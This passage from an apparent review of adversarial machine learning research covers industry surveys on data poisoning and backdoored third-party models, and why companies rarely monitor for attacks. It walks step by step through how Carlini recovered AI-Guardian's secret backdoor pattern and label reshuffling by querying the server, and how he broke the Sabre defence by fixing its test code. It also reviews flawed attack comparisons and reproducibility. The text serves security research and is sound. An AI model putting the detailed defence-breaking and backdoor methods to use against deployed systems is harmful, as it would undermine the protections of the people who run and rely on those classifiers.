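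The figures on poisoning also need careful interpretation, because an attacker can alter public data before a company collects it. Eighteen percent of participants took more than half of their training data, or an unknown share, from public sources. Almost half took a model from someone else and trained it further, so an attacker could plant a backdoor in that model without touching the company's data. Twelve of the 32 backdoor papers studied this kind of attack.

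Practitioners' data also differed from the usual benchmarks. Just over half of participants worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 numbers, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Nearly 38% relied on a subject-matter expert, and attackers might need similar expertise to make plausible changes to the data.

Participants described their own systems and may not have known every way an attacker could gain access to them. Most worked for companies based in Europe or North America. The survey also measured access, so it shows which attacks are possible, not which ones anyone attempts.

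### Would companies notice an attack?

The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that they do not happen, because few companies look for them. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about what kept them from defending their models. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and none reported monitoring a model for attacks afterwards.

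Mink and colleagues found three groups of obstacles. First, employers did not ask people to learn about these attacks, and most of the available material was research papers. Second, the practitioners could not judge their own risk, and some misunderstood the attacks. Third, companies had not settled who was responsible for defending a model, their security and machine learning teams rarely talked to each other, and defences ready for commercial use were hard to find.

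This partly explains why research on attacks has had little effect on practice. A more realistic threat model might help a company judge its risk, but the company would still have to decide which team has to act. With 21 participants, all hired through a freelancing website, the interviews can identify obstacles but not show how common each one is.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity. People with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning (p = 0.017 and 0.035 in two tests), while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference. The sample is too small to support much of a contrast between the two backgrounds, and one of the two tests for machine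 learning gave a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

### Papers since 2022

Nobody appears to have repeated the 88-paper survey for papers published since 2022, so there is no measurement of whether the attackers in them have become more realistic.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) found 21 attack papers and 4 defence papers on evasion at IEEE S&P and USENIX Security in 2023, so 84% were attacks. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 72%, which covers four conferences and every kind of attack. The count does not measure how realistic the attacks were, though the researchers who made it think reviewers pay too little attention to real-world constraints.

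Zhang makes a similar complaint about attacks that reconstruct private training data from the updates a model computes during training. These attacks often work best when an update comes from a single example.

Some researchers who test commercial products are at least aware of the argument about gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) cites it and considers an attacker who tries random changes instead of computing gradients.

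Anyone who repeats the survey should count papers on language models separately. Researchers can test a commercial chatbot by typing into it, but few could get access to a bank's fraud detector. So the share of papers that experiment on real systems could rise even if work on images and malware had not changed.

### Two defences at IEEE S&P

A paper can assume a realistic attacker and still report a false result. At IEEE S&P in 2023, Zhu, Zhang and Chen presented AI-Guardian, a defence that uses a backdoor. The defender chooses a secret pattern and a secret reshuffling of the labels, then trains the model to give the reshuffled label to any picture that carries the pattern. A handwritten 3 with the pattern might be labelled 7. To classify a picture, the server adds the pattern, runs the model and reverses the reshuffling. An attacker may know the model but not the pattern or the reshuffling,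 so adversarial examples made for the model without the pattern should fail on the server.

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered the secrets in three steps:

1. **Where the pattern lies.** The pattern replaces the pixels beneath it. Carlini changed one pixel at a time, and any pixel that made no difference to the server's answer had to lie under the pattern. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, this takes 785 queries.
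2. **How the labels are reshuffled.** Carlini tried to push pictures from each label to every other label on the bare model. This was easiest between labels that the reshuffling connected, because the training had already linked them.
3. **What the pattern looks like.** Carlini adjusted a trial pattern until the bare model gave the same answers with it as the server did.

Carlini's attack reduced AI-Guardian's robustness from a claimed 98% to 8%, and the defense's designers accepted that the attack worked. GPT-4 wrote all the code from Carlini's instructions, though Carlini thought writing it by hand would have been faster.

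The designers described a specific attacker with limited knowledge and argued that this attacker would have to hack the server to learn the secrets. That might well have satisfied the rules that USENIX and ACM CCS later introduced. But the designers did not test whether someone could work out the secrets by querying the server.

A year later, IEEE S&P published Sabre, a defence by Diallo and Patras that filters suspected noise out of an input before classifying it. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced its apparent strength to one line of the test code. The test replaced the filter's gradient with an approximation, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had done with other defences. Sabre's filter already had a useful gradient, so the approximation weakened the attack. When Carlini removed it, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero.

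Sabre's designers accepted this result and changed the code. Carlini broke the new version, and two more after it, by adding a function call, disabling a line and inserting a minus sign. The result was less clear on handwritten digits, where the second version turned every pixel black or white and Carlini's attack succeeded only 21% of the time. But a 2017 paper had reported a 13% success rate against that step alone, so the rest of Sabre seemed to add nothing. The designers did not confirm the last break.

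The designers also disputed some of the criticism. When Carlini complained that they had tested no adaptive attack, they replied that they had taken the term to mean choosing the best of several standard attacks. They also said their threat model covered only white-box attackers who use gradients, which excluded random noise and gradient-free attacks. Carlini answered that anyone who can compute a gradient can also ignore it. The designers were using the threat model to justify not testing attacks that a real attacker could easily run.

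In both papers, reviewers could have seen warning signs without running any code. The AI-Guardian paper reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when each pixel could change by twice its full range, which lets an attacker replace the picture with a different one. The Sabre paper reported about 93% accuracy when every pixel could move by half its range, which is enough to turn any picture solid grey. It also reported that its speech classifier's accuracy rose from 83.57% on ordinary recordings to 95.40% under one of the attacks. The checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 covers most of these signs.

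Reviewers of the earlier broken defences had a better excuse for missing the faults, which took new attacks to find. Still, two papers are too few to give a failure rate for IEEE S&P, especially as Carlini chose AI-Guardian partly because it looked insecure. AI-Guardian was presumably one of the four evasion defences counted for 2023, which would make it a quarter of that group.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* makes a seemingly opposite complaint, that reviewers have become too suspicious of defences and reject some because an adaptive attack might exist, without having a specific one in mind. Both complaints could be justified, since reviewers who neither work through a checklist nor run the code can easily reject sound defences and accept broken ones.

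### Unfair comparisons between attacks

Attack papers can also be unreliable. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, reviewed 164 attacks on image classifiers, 102 of them from major security and machine learning conferences. They sorted the attacks by what the attacker has:

- whether the attacker can query the model before the final attempt
- what the model returns, which may be only a label, scores for the few most likely labels, or scores for all of them
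- how good the attacker's own data are
- how much data the attacker has

Most of the attacks fell into a few combinations, and researchers had neglected several that occur in practice. One of these was a model that returns scores only for its few most likely labels. Suya and colleagues adapted existing methods to this case and beat every earlier attack designed for it, but did worse than the best attacks that use only a label. An attacker with more information should never do worse, because they can ignore the extra scores, so the result shows how little work had gone into this setting.

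Suya and colleagues also found papers that compared a new attack with older attacks given fewer resources. In one case, only the new attack could use substitute models that the attacker had trained or downloaded. When Suya and colleagues gave the older attack access to substitute models too, it did better than the new one, which overturned the paper's main claim.

Researchers also often compare attacks after the same number of steps, although some attacks take much longer per step. If one attack takes a second per step and another takes a fifth of a second, the slower one may be ahead after ten steps, but the faster one can take 50 steps in ten seconds. A real attacker cares about what works in the time available, and some attacks had notably higher success rates when Suya and colleagues compared them by time. Query counts in the phishing competition were misleading for a similar reason.

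The review covers both kinds of conference but doesn't compare their error rates, so it isn't evidence that reviewers at either kind catch these mistakes more often.

### Whether the code runs

Carlini could test Sabre because its designers had released their code. In *Get in Researchers; We’re Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) checked how often this is possible for machine learning papers at the four main security conferences. They spent more than eight person-years examining nearly 750 papers from 2013 to 2022, including many that use machine learning as a tool.

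*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) summarises their finding that 40% of the papers had artifacts and 44% of those artifacts ran, so about 18% of papers came with working code. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* puts the share that ran at 46% and reports that only 20% of the tested code reproduced the paper's results. When code fails to run, other researchers can't easily check the result, though it may still be correct, since old code often depends on software that has since changed.

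More recent evidence covers whether code is available, not whether it reproduces the results. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) gathered artifact records for 2,268 papers published at the same conferences from 2023 to 2025, and obtained source code for 1,388. USENIX Security accounted for 510 of these and NDSS for 181, partly because USENIX publishes far more papers.

Formal artifact evaluation is a limited safeguard because at most conferences it is voluntary and comes too late to keep a flawed paper out. For some badges, evaluators check that the code is complete and runs, but not that it produced the numbers in the paper. An evaluator could have run Sabre's original tests successfully without noticing the line that weakened the attack.
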